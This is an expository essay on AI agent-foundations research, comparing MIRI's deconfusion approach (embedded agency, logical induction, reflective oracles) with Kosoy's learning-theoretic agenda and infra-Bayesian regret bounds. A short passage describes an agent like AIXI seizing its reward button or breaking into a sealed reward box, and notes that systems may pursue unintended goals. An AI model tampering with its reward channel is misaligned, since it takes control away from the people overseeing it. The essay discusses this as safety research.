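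These are success stories picked with hindsight, and Faraday could test his ideas in a laboratory. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes doing research without such tests. He reads mathematics books, paces around thinking and tries to prove theorems, and he has never felt that he needed an experiment. He believes that decades of living among people have given him enough information about agents, but that he doesn't yet understand it. One commenter objected that people hear about the elegant mathematics that proved useful, but never about the far larger amount that didn't. Another replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that pure thought produced information theory and the Turing machine. The historical cases show that clearing up concepts can start a science, but they provide little evidence of how often the attempt fails.

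### Aiming a rocket without Newton

A month before Soares's update, Yudkowsky (2018) argued for this research in a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. It is set in a world that has aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newton's laws. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares its initials with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Alfonso, a sceptic, would point a "spaceplane" at the Moon and let the pilot steer. Beth answers that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at any destination in the sky, so it hardly matters who launches it.

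Beth's institute is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso objects that no one will ever reach the Moon by cannon. Beth knows this, but she uses cannons because gunners have centuries of mathematics for predicting exactly where a ball will land, whereas her colleagues can't prove that a realistic rocket won't fly around the Earth in a perfect square. Anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that her institute can't solve it.

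Newton's solution, which Beth doesn't have, is short. If there is no air, a ball fired horizontally falls $\tfrac12 g t^2$ in a short time $t$, or 4.9 metres in the first second, whatever its speed. Meanwhile the ground curves away beneath it. On a sphere of radius $R$, the drop over a short distance $d$ is about $d^2/2R$. At speed $v$ the distance is $vt$, and the ball gets no closer to the ground if the two drops are equal:

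$$\frac{g t^2}{2}=\frac{(vt)^2}{2R}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v=\sqrt{gR}\approx 7.9\ \text{km per second}$$

This is useless advice for gunners, but it introduces the concept of an orbit, a fall that never reaches the ground. The same concept explains why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun, a basic question that nobody in Beth's world can answer.

Alfonso repeatedly asks which accident each piece of mathematics would prevent. He can't imagine a pilot getting into trouble because nobody knew how to add up tiny vectors, and Beth tells him that he is drawing "much too straight a line" from her mathematics to rocket designs. MIRI had used the rocket comparison in an earlier essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), to explain its interest in logical uncertainty, the question of how confident to be in mathematical statements that one hasn't proved. The researchers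 hope to give future developers what Soares calls an "unobstructed view of the problem". They did not have in mind a particular AI system that would fail without a theory of logical uncertainty, and Demski and Garrabrant likewise write in *Embedded Agency* that they are certainly not imagining future AI systems written in second-order logic.

The dialogue explains this kind of research well, but it is weaker as evidence that MIRI chose the right puzzles. Readers know that the cannonball puzzle leads to Newton's physics, but Beth doesn't, and she admits that it is hard to tell in advance which questions will matter.

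### Moving a concept inside the world

*Embedded Agency* never sets out its method as a list of steps, but Demski and Garrabrant take up many of their puzzles in roughly this order:

1. They take a concept that works for an agent outside its world, such as Alexei with his video game.
2. They move the concept inside the world and try to apply it to Emmy.
3. They look for the point where it stops making sense. This may be a paradox, or it may be what programmers call a type error, in which an operation receives the wrong kind of thing, such as a request for the square root of a word.
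4. They strip away detail until they have the smallest puzzle that still shows the fault.
5. They try out repairs to find which assumption has failed.

The simplest example is argmax, the operation in AIXI's rule that takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the highest score. If jumping earns Alexei 7 points and ducking earns him 3, argmax returns "jump". To work this out, he needs a score for ducking too, although he will never duck.

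Argmax needs a function from actions to outcomes. Emmy has only a world, which doesn't contain the outcomes of actions she doesn't take, so applying argmax to it is a type error. Demski and Garrabrant reduce the difficulty to a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, which an agent can get wrong even when it knows everything about the situation.

Theorists can easily miss the assumption that fails, because they make it while setting the puzzle. We describe a situation, put one agent into it, see that it does badly and try another. Before we test any agent, we have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole. Demski and Garrabrant call this division "most of the work", and Emmy has nobody outside her world to do it for her.

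A reader of Bensinger's (2018) *On MIRI's new research directions*, a forum notice of Soares's update, suspected that MIRI was creating some of this confusion itself. In machine learning, "optimization" usually means finding the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function. MIRI also uses the word for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, and the reader thought the two activities have little in common. The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't explain the second meaning. Argmax describes the search for a highest point, but Demski and Garrabrant complain that no equally clear account exists of what Emmy does.

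In another case the procedure leads to a mathematical result. An agent may solve a problem by searching through programs until it finds one that performs well, and then has to decide whether to trust that program. Demski and Garrabrant reduce this to finding a program that prints 1 forever. A single 0 is a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code, so the only evidence about a program is its output so far.

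Let $W_p$ be the time until program $p$ prints its first 0. Some programs never print one. Among all the others of length $L$, let $BB(L)$ be the longest wait. An observer who wants to be certain about a program of length $L$ has to watch it for that long. But $BB$ is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than anything a computer can calculate. Averaging over programs doesn't help. Even if all the others were easy cases, the average wait would be about

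$$\frac{BB(L)}{2^{L}}$$

and this still outgrows every computable function, because $2^L$ is itself computable. Slightly longer programs can also delay the first 0 enormously, so it doesn't help much to restrict the search to fast programs. The failed assumption is that enough good behaviour will eventually prove a program safe. Demski and Garrabrant connect this puzzle to research on learning methods that avoid rare catastrophes, or traps, which is also the subject of Kosoy's delegation theorems.

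Sometimes a better concept removes the problem. People might teach AIXI by pressing a reward button whenever it does something they like, but AIXI would then use its intelligence to seize the button. They could build the button into the agent as a sealed box that punishes tampering, but an agent that wants high readings from the box will still try to break in. Daniel Dewey proposes instead that the agent use the box to evaluate the expected outcomes of its plans. The box as it is today would then give a bad rating to any plan to tamper with it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this makes the problem vanish. That leaves the different problem of specifying what the box should value. If it values whatever a certain person wants, the agent may give that person a drug that makes them want only the drug.

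### Mathematics from the start

Mathematics is part of deconfusion, not something that starts after a stage of philosophical reflection. The Busy Beaver argument shows this, and so does the work of Beth's institute. Beth shares Alfonso's impatience with philosophy, so her institute keeps to well-defined mathematical questions that probably have answers.

Beth uses mathematics so early mainly because it lets people find out they are wrong. If one researcher claims that a design behaves one way in a certain scenario, another can show that it doesn't, and the first can then try to repair it. Beth has also argued with people who bring her enormous flowcharts of gears and rudders. Whenever she explains why such a rocket might miss the Moon, they reply that theirs won't, and their plans are too vague for anyone to refute.

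She doesn't expect a theorem to guarantee a safe landing. A proof that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum leaves out the weather, but engineers may be able to make the rocket work by adding steering jets. Without an argument that solid, she thinks the chance of success is roughly zero.

Kosoy treats the desideratum as the goal and uses theorems to show whether any agent can meet it, whereas Soares treats a theorem mainly as a sign that someone has become less confused. Logical induction, for instance, excited him mainly because nobody could have written down any theory of its kind a few years earlier, and he cared less about the particular algorithm. Altair's 2025 account of his work also puts deconfusion first. His methods are almost entirely mathematical, but he is still trying to find out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

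Kosoy also uses toy problems to expose bad definitions. Her two-button panel shows that an agent can fail a requirement of vanishing regret because of an unlucky guess. She responds by changing the requirement or the setting, for example by adding an advisor. When a toy problem goes wrong, Demski and Garrabrant instead ask what the agent was supposed to be doing.

Altair's favourite precedent is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which supports both strategies. Altair says that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers, but the paper addresses David Hilbert's earlier question of whether a definite method exists for deciding if any given logical formula is provable. The demand therefore came first, but nobody had said exactly what counts as a "definite method". Turing analysed what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, turned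 this into a definition, and proved that no such method exists. Hilbert's question gave him more reason to look for the definition, and he needed the definition to prove the answer.

### Half the battle

Soares argues against starting from a specification because he doesn't think anyone can write the right one yet. He writes that precisely naming a problem is "half the battle", and MIRI was still confused about how to name this one.

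Soares illustrates the difficulty with the Go program AlphaGo, which would not try to take over the world however much computing power it had, partly because it reasons only about a board. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, so a safety specification might need to define what that means. The definition could require that the system's hypotheses literally include the true universe, but ancient humans reasoned well about the world without any idea that equations might describe it. It could instead require an internal model that represents the whole of reality in miniature, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's belief in a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard doesn't. Soares suspects these questions are themselves confused.

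*Embedded Agency* mentions Laurent Orseau's definition of intelligence for an agent inside its world. Orseau imagines a superintelligent designer who considers reality from outside and chooses which agent to place there. The definition is precise, but the designer is outside the world, as Alexei is, so Emmy still can't use it to work out how to think from inside hers.

The definition of regret is open to the same objection, because it requires a world into which one can plug different policies. Alexei's game is such a world, but applying the definition to Emmy assumes the boundary between agent and world that Demski and Garrabrant are trying to understand.

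Soares doesn't expect AI developers to clear up these concepts in the normal course of their work. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, and humans pursue ice cream and birth control rather than the spread of their genes. Developers could likewise reach general intelligence by trial and error, and find that the system pursues goals other than the ones they selected for. He also expects some confusions to clear only after others have, so a larger team might not make up for a late start.

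### Kosoy's answer

Kosoy had cleared up a confusion of her own by formalising its terms. She told Petillo that the danger from AI became real to her when she saw that values could be formalised as a utility function and an agent as an optimal policy for it. Once each term had a rigorous meaning, she no longer saw the argument as "philosophical hand waving".

In her 2018 agenda, she conjectured that every natural concept has a useful mathematical theory. She thinks intelligence has one because it does so much to shape the physical world, though nobody expects one for Rococo architecture or the exact coastline of Africa. If she is right, a theorist who starts with a crude definition has something definite to work towards. Altair's critic doubted a similar assumption, suggesting that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalises neatly. That doubt counts against both strategies,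 since deconfusion also assumes there is a clear concept to find.

Kosoy also argued that some mathematical languages are better guides than others. She uses intuitions from learning theory to decide what a natural answer to a philosophical question would look like, and considers this a head-on approach. In her view, causal networks and formal logic bring in assumptions that the problem doesn't contain. A causal network is a diagram of which things influence which, so someone has to supply the arrows. An agent that reasons by formal logic needs axioms, and in MIRI's puzzles it often knows its own source code too. One reader of *Embedded Agency* asked how Emmy could ever be certain of her code, or even that she is a computer. Demski and Garrabrant answer that they use the possibility of machines knowing their own actions only to show that something about choice is unclear, and that they don't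 predict trouble from such machines.

A learner, by contrast, begins with actions, observations and a set of hypotheses, and must find out the rest. Kosoy told Petillo that learning captures most of what matters in thinking, and that recent progress in AI strongly supports this view. The success of learning algorithms is good evidence that they can produce capable behaviour, but weaker evidence that the theory describes agents correctly, because learning theory makes its own assumption that the agent acts and observes through a fixed channel.

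Kosoy was aware of this and proposed a way to express the problem in her own terms. She treats any event that destroys the agent or rewrites its code as a move into a state it can never leave. The reward in that state is the expected value of everything that happens in the universe without the agent. A question about the boundary between agent and world becomes a question about traps, which can be stated exactly in learning theory. The question is still hard, because an agent that enters such a state can no longer use what it learns there, and Kosoy regarded delegation to an advisor as only a partial solution. Her translation also assumes a channel that stays intact until something breaks it, whereas Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of agents that never had one.

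## How does each strategy handle a world too large for the agent to model?

Nonrealizability is the first problem on which both strategies have produced theorems. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy traces it to limits on computing. She argues that an agent can come close to the best policy for its prior only if it can work out, in reasonable time, how to act well under each of its hypotheses, which usually means it can simulate each of them. No agent can simulate the physical world, which contains its own computer and everyone else's, so the true world will not be among its hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant reached the same conclusion about Emmy.

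### What survives when every hypothesis is wrong

In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, Demski and Garrabrant single out one Bayesian guarantee that doesn't depend on realizability. They treat each hypothesis $h$ as an expert who gives probabilities for what will happen, and its prior weight $\pi(h)$ as the agent's initial trust in that expert. The agent's own prediction is the average of the experts' predictions, weighted by trust. The probability $P(e)$ that it gives to any sequence of evidence $e$ is therefore at least $\pi(h)\,h(e)$, and taking logarithms gives

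$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(e)}-\log_2\frac{1}{h(e)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

The left side measures, in bits, how much worse the agent has predicted than the expert. If its initial trust in the expert was 1 in 1,024, the agent can never fall more than 10 bits behind, no matter how long the sequence is or how wrong all the experts are.

This guarantee doesn't stop the agent from holding badly wrong beliefs. Suppose the gambler's left lever pays out half the time, but the gambler considers only 80 and 20 percent possible. Wins and losses are then equally likely, and each one shifts the gambler's odds by a factor of four. The gambler is more than 99.9 percent sure that left is the good lever when wins are five ahead, and equally sure that it's the bad one when losses are five ahead. The difference between wins and losses follows a random walk that reaches both points infinitely often, so the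 gambler will keep swinging between these false beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent's probabilities may not match real frequencies, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify what causes what.

Choosing actions is harder still, because an agent sees only the results of what it does, and it can predict those well while knowing little about the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant cite two optimality results for AIXI's actions, and both assume realizability. The first is that AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the world is drawn at random from its prior, which is true almost by definition. The second is that a version of AIXI that uses posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling) eventually acts optimally in any world that a program with a source of random numbers could produce.

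### A grain of truth

A theorist studying a single agent can at least assume realizability without contradiction, but with several agents that may be impossible. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players can't both predict each other well enough to win more often than not. If each player tries to predict the other by simulating them, neither simulation will ever finish.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that play in an infinitely repeated game converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if all players act optimally on their beliefs and those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some positive probability to the strategies the others are really using. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains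 the best replies to beliefs about that class.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They consider a class of strategies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever", along with one that never defects first. Whatever a player believes about which of these the opponent is using, the best reply is also in the class. This is no longer true if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting, so enlarging the class tends to create best replies outside it.

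Leike and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every agent access to a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and $T$ may query the same oracle. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below $p$. It may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$, and it has similar freedom if $T$ sometimes runs forever without an output.

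This freedom is enough to prevent contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle returns yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below one half, the program would usually output 1, so the oracle would have to return yes every time, making $q$ equal to 1. If $q$ were above one half, the same reasoning would make it 0, so only $q=\tfrac12$ is consistent.

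Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class that contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for a wide range of priors over the class. They prove that agents using Thompson sampling converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if they start without knowing the rules of the game. Bayes-optimal agents may fail to converge because avoiding possible traps can keep them from exploring enough. No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but an algorithm can produce successive answers that eventually settle on the right ones, though it never indicates when they have settled.

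Wyeth, Hutter, Leike, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 proof had concentrated on Thompson sampling and did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem about Bayesian players. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, they proved the missing result for repeated games with known rules. Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to a prior over whole universes, each containing both the agent's policy and its environment.

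Kosoy objects that all the agents must share one oracle. For example, two drivers approach each other on a road without traffic laws. Each asks an oracle whether the other is more likely to keep left, then keeps to the side the oracle predicts. One reflective oracle answers yes to both drivers and another answers no to both, and either oracle's answers come true if both drivers use it. If each driver uses a different one of these oracles, they crash, and both answers are false. Wyeth and colleagues write that the oracle selects a "commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs, so their solution also builds in this coordination.

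MIRI acknowledges the further limitation that agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their own beliefs. They regain realizability by being even less like the embedded agent Emmy than AIXI is.

### A market in mathematical claims

Emmy might know the laws of physics and the exact state of the early universe, and still be unable to calculate tomorrow's weather. Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7, for example, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a claim must be at least as probable as whatever implies it. Anyone certain of the axioms should therefore already be certain of the digit.

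Demski and Garrabrant explain why it doesn't work to begin with beliefs that break this rule and update them whenever someone proves a theorem. No computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a rich mathematical theory, so every hypothesis in a computable prior is wrong. As more proofs arrive, the reasoner's beliefs oscillate wildly, much like the gambler's.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a partial solution based on an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner sets the prices every day, and a price of 75 cents means that it considers the claim 75 percent likely. Meanwhile, a slow process, like a community of mathematicians, publishes more and more theorems. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, using any strategy that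 a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. It gains 50 cents a day from that point on, without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploitation and define it as follows. Let $T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$ at the market's prices. Let $\mathbb{W}$ be any assignment of true and false to the claims that agrees with the theorems published by day $n$ and with elementary logic. The trader exploits the market if the values

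$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)$$

taken over all days $n$ and all such assignments, are bounded below but not above. In other words, the trader's losses have a limit and its profits don't. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner can meet this criterion by constructing one:

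1. Their algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, taking more of them into account every day.
2. It limits how much each trader can lose, and adds their trades together with smaller and smaller weights, which produces one combined trader.
3. On day $n$ it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided that traders adjust their trades smoothly as prices change. Since $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots$ never exceeds 1, the combined trader can never make more than a dollar. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

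Many properties of good reasoning follow because a trader could make money if the reasoner lacked them. If the price of a claim kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could earn at least 20 cents each time by buying below 40 and selling above 60, so the price must settle down. In the limit, the prices also form a consistent probability distribution. If a program can quickly generate a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high probabilities, often long before anyone proves them. If nobody can efficiently predict the digits of $\pi$, it learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that some distant digit is a 7.

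None of the traders needs a complete model of mathematics. For example, one trader might compare the prices of a claim and its double negation, then buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one, without judging whether the claim is true. Logical induction can work without a correct hypothesis because the market's prices come to reflect many partial regularities of this sort.

The main weakness of logical induction is that almost all its guarantees concern the limit. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the criterion is met, so a logical inductor could give absurd answers for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor and that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently.

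The criterion is also a desideratum in Kosoy's sense. Nobody knew what a satisfactory theory of uncertain mathematical reasoning would look like, so Garrabrant and colleagues collected properties that earlier writers had wanted such a reasoner to have. They formalised one, resistance to exploitation, found an algorithm that provably has it, and showed that formal versions of ten others follow from it. MIRI's best-known result thus came from stating a guarantee and then meeting it, although Soares valued it mainly as evidence that his colleagues had become less confused. Much of the achievement was finding the right guarantee to aim for, which is the part that deconfusion emphasises.

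### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism also allows a learner to know one regularity without modelling everything else, but here the hypotheses themselves are incomplete. Each hypothesis is a convex set $\Psi$ of probability distributions, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The agent values an action by its expected reward $f$ under the least favourable distribution in the set,

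$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]$$

and chooses the action for which this value is highest. This is the maximin rule. It applies to Knightian uncertainty, for which the agent has no probabilities. Within each distribution, the agent still averages over chance events in the ordinary way.

On AXRP, Kosoy illustrated the idea with a world that consists of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that all the odd-numbered bits are 0, while the even-numbered bits may be anything. It corresponds to the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to zeros in the odd positions. Suppose the agent can bet on each bit, winning $1 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong, or can sit the round out. Its worst-case results are:

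| | Bet on 0 | Bet on 1 | No bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd bit | +$1 | −$1 | $0 |
| Even bit | −$1 | −$1 | $0 |

Over 100 bits, the agent bets on 0 in the 50 odd-numbered positions and doesn't bet on the other 50, so it makes $50 whatever the even bits are. A Bayesian who gives each even bit an 80 percent chance of being 0 expects to make 60 cents from each bet on one. If the even bits come from someone who can predict these bets, the Bayesian may lose all 50 of them and finish with no net gain.

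The maximin rule doesn't always lead to inaction. If a correct bet on an even bit paid $1.50, the agent could toss a coin to decide which side to take. As long as nobody could predict the toss, it would win $1.50 half the time and lose $1 half the time, for an average gain of 25 cents.

Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution and makes definite predictions about the even bits. A Bayesian agent can only work with distributions simple enough to compute, so it is in effect certain that the whole world is that simple. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn the pattern in the odd bits even if no computer could produce the even bits.

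An infra-Bayesian agent starts with a prior over many sets of distributions. If the true world lies within one of these sets, the agent can learn this and benefit from it. Infra-Bayesianism therefore still assumes realizability, but in a much weaker form. A theorist could satisfy this assumption trivially by including the set of all distributions, but that hypothesis guarantees only the worst possible reward. A useful guarantee requires at least one hypothesis that is both true and informative about something that affects the reward.

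Updating on evidence is more complicated than in Bayesian theory. Kosoy told Filan that if the agent simply updates each distribution in the set, it may abandon its own plans. An urn like those in Daniel Ellsberg's work on ambiguity shows how this happens. It contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is green, the agent wins $1. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball isn't green, and can win $1 by correctly guessing whether it is red or blue.

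Before the draw, the best plan is to guess blue, because the agent then wins with any of the 60 balls that aren't red, which gives it a probability of exactly two thirds. Planning to guess red guarantees only one third, because there may be no green balls. Suppose the agent now hears that the ball isn't green, and updates every distribution. There may be no blue balls, so the worst-case probability of winning with blue is 0, while with red it is still one third, and the agent switches to red, against its earlier plan.

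Kosoy and Appel's remedy is for the agent to keep track of what it would have won in the cases that the evidence has ruled out. If $b$ is the fraction of blue balls, the agent would have won on green with probability $\tfrac23-b$, and it adds this amount to the value of both guesses:

$$\text{blue: } b+\left(\tfrac23-b\right)=\tfrac23\qquad\qquad \text{red: } \tfrac13+\left(\tfrac23-b\right)=1-b\;\ge\;\tfrac13$$

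Blue is still worth two thirds, and red may be worth only one third, so the agent sticks to its plan.

Byrnes suggested that logical induction and infra-Bayesianism address the same problem. The two are closely alike, since a logical-induction trader that bets only on double negations and an infra-Bayesian hypothesis about only the odd bits both capture part of a world and leave the rest open. Kosoy replied that logical induction covers passive prediction and not action. The difference is important because the traders see the same theorems whatever the reasoner does, while an agent that acts never sees what its other options would have led to. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, or even choose what to think about.

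### Regret without a complete model

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove how well an acting agent can do with incomplete hypotheses. In each of $T$ rounds the agent takes an action, makes an observation and calculates its reward $r_t$. A model $M$ gives a convex set of distributions for each action, and nature may pick any distribution in the set. Nature may also change its pick from round to round in response to what the agent has done. If $f^M(a)$ is the worst expected reward that $M$ allows for action $a$, the regret of a policy $\pi$ is

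$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\,\models\, M}\left(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\right)$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all the ways nature can behave consistently with $M$. The formula compares the agent with what it could have guaranteed if it had known $M$. This is a lower standard than the best action in hindsight.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a machine with two levers. The left lever pays out between 30 and 70 percent of the time and the right lever between 40 and 80 percent. An unknown mechanism resets the exact chances before every pull. The right lever guarantees an average of 40 coins per hundred pulls and the left only 30, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the right one. If the left lever pays out 70 percent of the time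 and the right one 40, the agent earns 30 fewer coins per hundred pulls than it could have, but it has no regret by Appel and Kosoy's definition. An agent that always pulled the left lever could miss up to 50. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the right lever, though other priors would lead to the left one.

Appel and Kosoy have good reason to use the lower standard, because earlier work showed that in some worlds of this kind, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

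The algorithm learns which hypotheses are true by running a prediction market. The idea comes partly from *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of logical induction. Each hypothesis has its own bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions fall outside what it allows. Another, pessimistic bettor profits when the market's predictions of reward are too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so none of them can keep profiting forever. With a million hypotheses, the market's total error over all rounds stays below about 19 with 99 percent confidence, on a scale where the error in one round is at most 1. Logical induction has no comparable finite-time bound.

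Appel and Kosoy apply their theory to worlds with $S$ states and $A$ actions, in which the agent plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. They prove a regret bound of

$$\tilde{O}\left(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\right)$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The best previous bound was $\tilde{O}(H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2})$, with one of the two factors of $H$ due to a different scale for rewards. For the guaranteed regret per episode to fall to a tenth, the new bound needs 100 times as many episodes and the old one 1,000 times as many.

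However, the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. If we put both bounds on the same reward scale and ignore constants and logarithms, the new one is better only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. With ten states and two actions, this threshold is 20 million episodes.

They also improve Kosoy's earlier result for robust linear bandits, a setting in which $Z$ numbers specify each hypothesis. The regret bound is now proportional to $Z$ instead of $Z^2$, and still grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. For general hypothesis classes, their upper and lower bounds are far apart. In one case the upper bound grows as $T^{3/4}$ and the lower as $T^{1/2}$, even without counting the regret from estimation.

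*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) returns to passive prediction with incomplete hypotheses. One of its examples is a car whose motion obeys physical laws that a learner can discover, while the driver may do anything the car allows. In each round the learner predicts a set of possible outcomes. It makes a mistake if the actual outcome is outside the set, or if the set includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the unavoidable number of mistakes over $N$ rounds either stays constant, grows as $\sqrt{N}$, or equals $N$. In the standard theory, where every hypothesis gives a single answer, only the constant and linear cases occur.

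One of Kosoy's classes shows where the square root comes from. It has infinitely many numbered switches, each of which shows 0 or 1 when tested. One special switch can only show 1, and the others may show either. The learner never finds out directly that a prediction of "0 or 1" was too cautious, and an ordinary switch may show 1 many times in a row. Over $N$ rounds, a sensible strategy is to predict "0 or 1" for a switch until it has shown 1 $\sqrt{N}$ times without a 0, and only "1" after that. The learner is then too cautious about the special switch at most $\sqrt{N}$ times. An ordinary switch can cause a mistake only after $\sqrt{N}$ tests, so there are at most $\sqrt{N}$ of those mistakes too. Over 10,000 rounds the total is at most 200, and Kosoy's lower bound shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

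Her theorems assume that one of the incomplete hypotheses is true. She leaves open the case where all of them are false, and reports that the classical methods don't seem to work there.

### What nobody can compute yet

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on a machine where one lever pays out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In some worlds, which they call risky, the better lever also occasionally costs 1,000 coins. The agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which lever is better, but no probability to whether the world is risky.

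When 99 percent of the worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1 percent to be risky had a median regret of about 610 coins and a catastrophe rate of 65 percent. The infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6 coins and a catastrophe rate of 4 percent, exactly the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When 99 percent of the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Infra-Bayesian caution therefore helps when the alternative is a badly wrong prior, but can increase regret substantially otherwise.

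This agent makes only one-step decisions and considers only a few hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm covers more complex worlds but isn't computationally efficient. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and only polynomially in the number of states, actions and steps. Even a positive answer would apply only to worlds whose states someone could list.

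The situation is not much better in ordinary learning theory. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that every prior with a known efficient, nearly optimal agent had serious shortcomings. These priors exclude traps, usually don't favor simple explanations, and are too limited to describe the real world. Nobody has proved that an efficient agent can learn from a rich class of incomplete hypotheses either.

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines rationality only for an agent much bigger than its world, even though they write that the answers to their own puzzles "don't need to run". An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses can be far simpler than the world, which removes one reason for the agent to be so large. But the agent still won't fit inside its world if finding a good policy takes more computation than the world can supply.

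## How does each strategy handle counterfactuals and self-reference?

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant use the choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill to show how hard it is for an agent inside its world to reason about counterfactuals, meaning what would happen if it took an action it may not take.

### The five-and-ten problem

The agent in this puzzle cares only about money. Let $A$ be the bill it takes and $U$ the amount it ends up with. In ordinary probability theory, the agent would rate the ten by how much money it expects to have, given that it takes the ten. But suppose it already knows that it will take the five. Then $A=10$ has probability zero, and the calculation breaks down:

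$$P(U=10\mid A=10)=\frac{P(U=10\text{ and }A=10)}{P(A=10)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

The formula gives the ten no value at all, so the agent has nothing to compare with the five.

An agent that reasons by formal proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that knows its own source code and that of its very simple universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get $x$, and if I take the 10 I get $y$", with $x$ greater than $y$. It takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten otherwise. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though the ten is worth more and is the default.

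The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. If the system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then it can prove $P$. Writing $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable", we have

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

A consistent system cannot prove that all its proofs are reliable. It can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. For example, if it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

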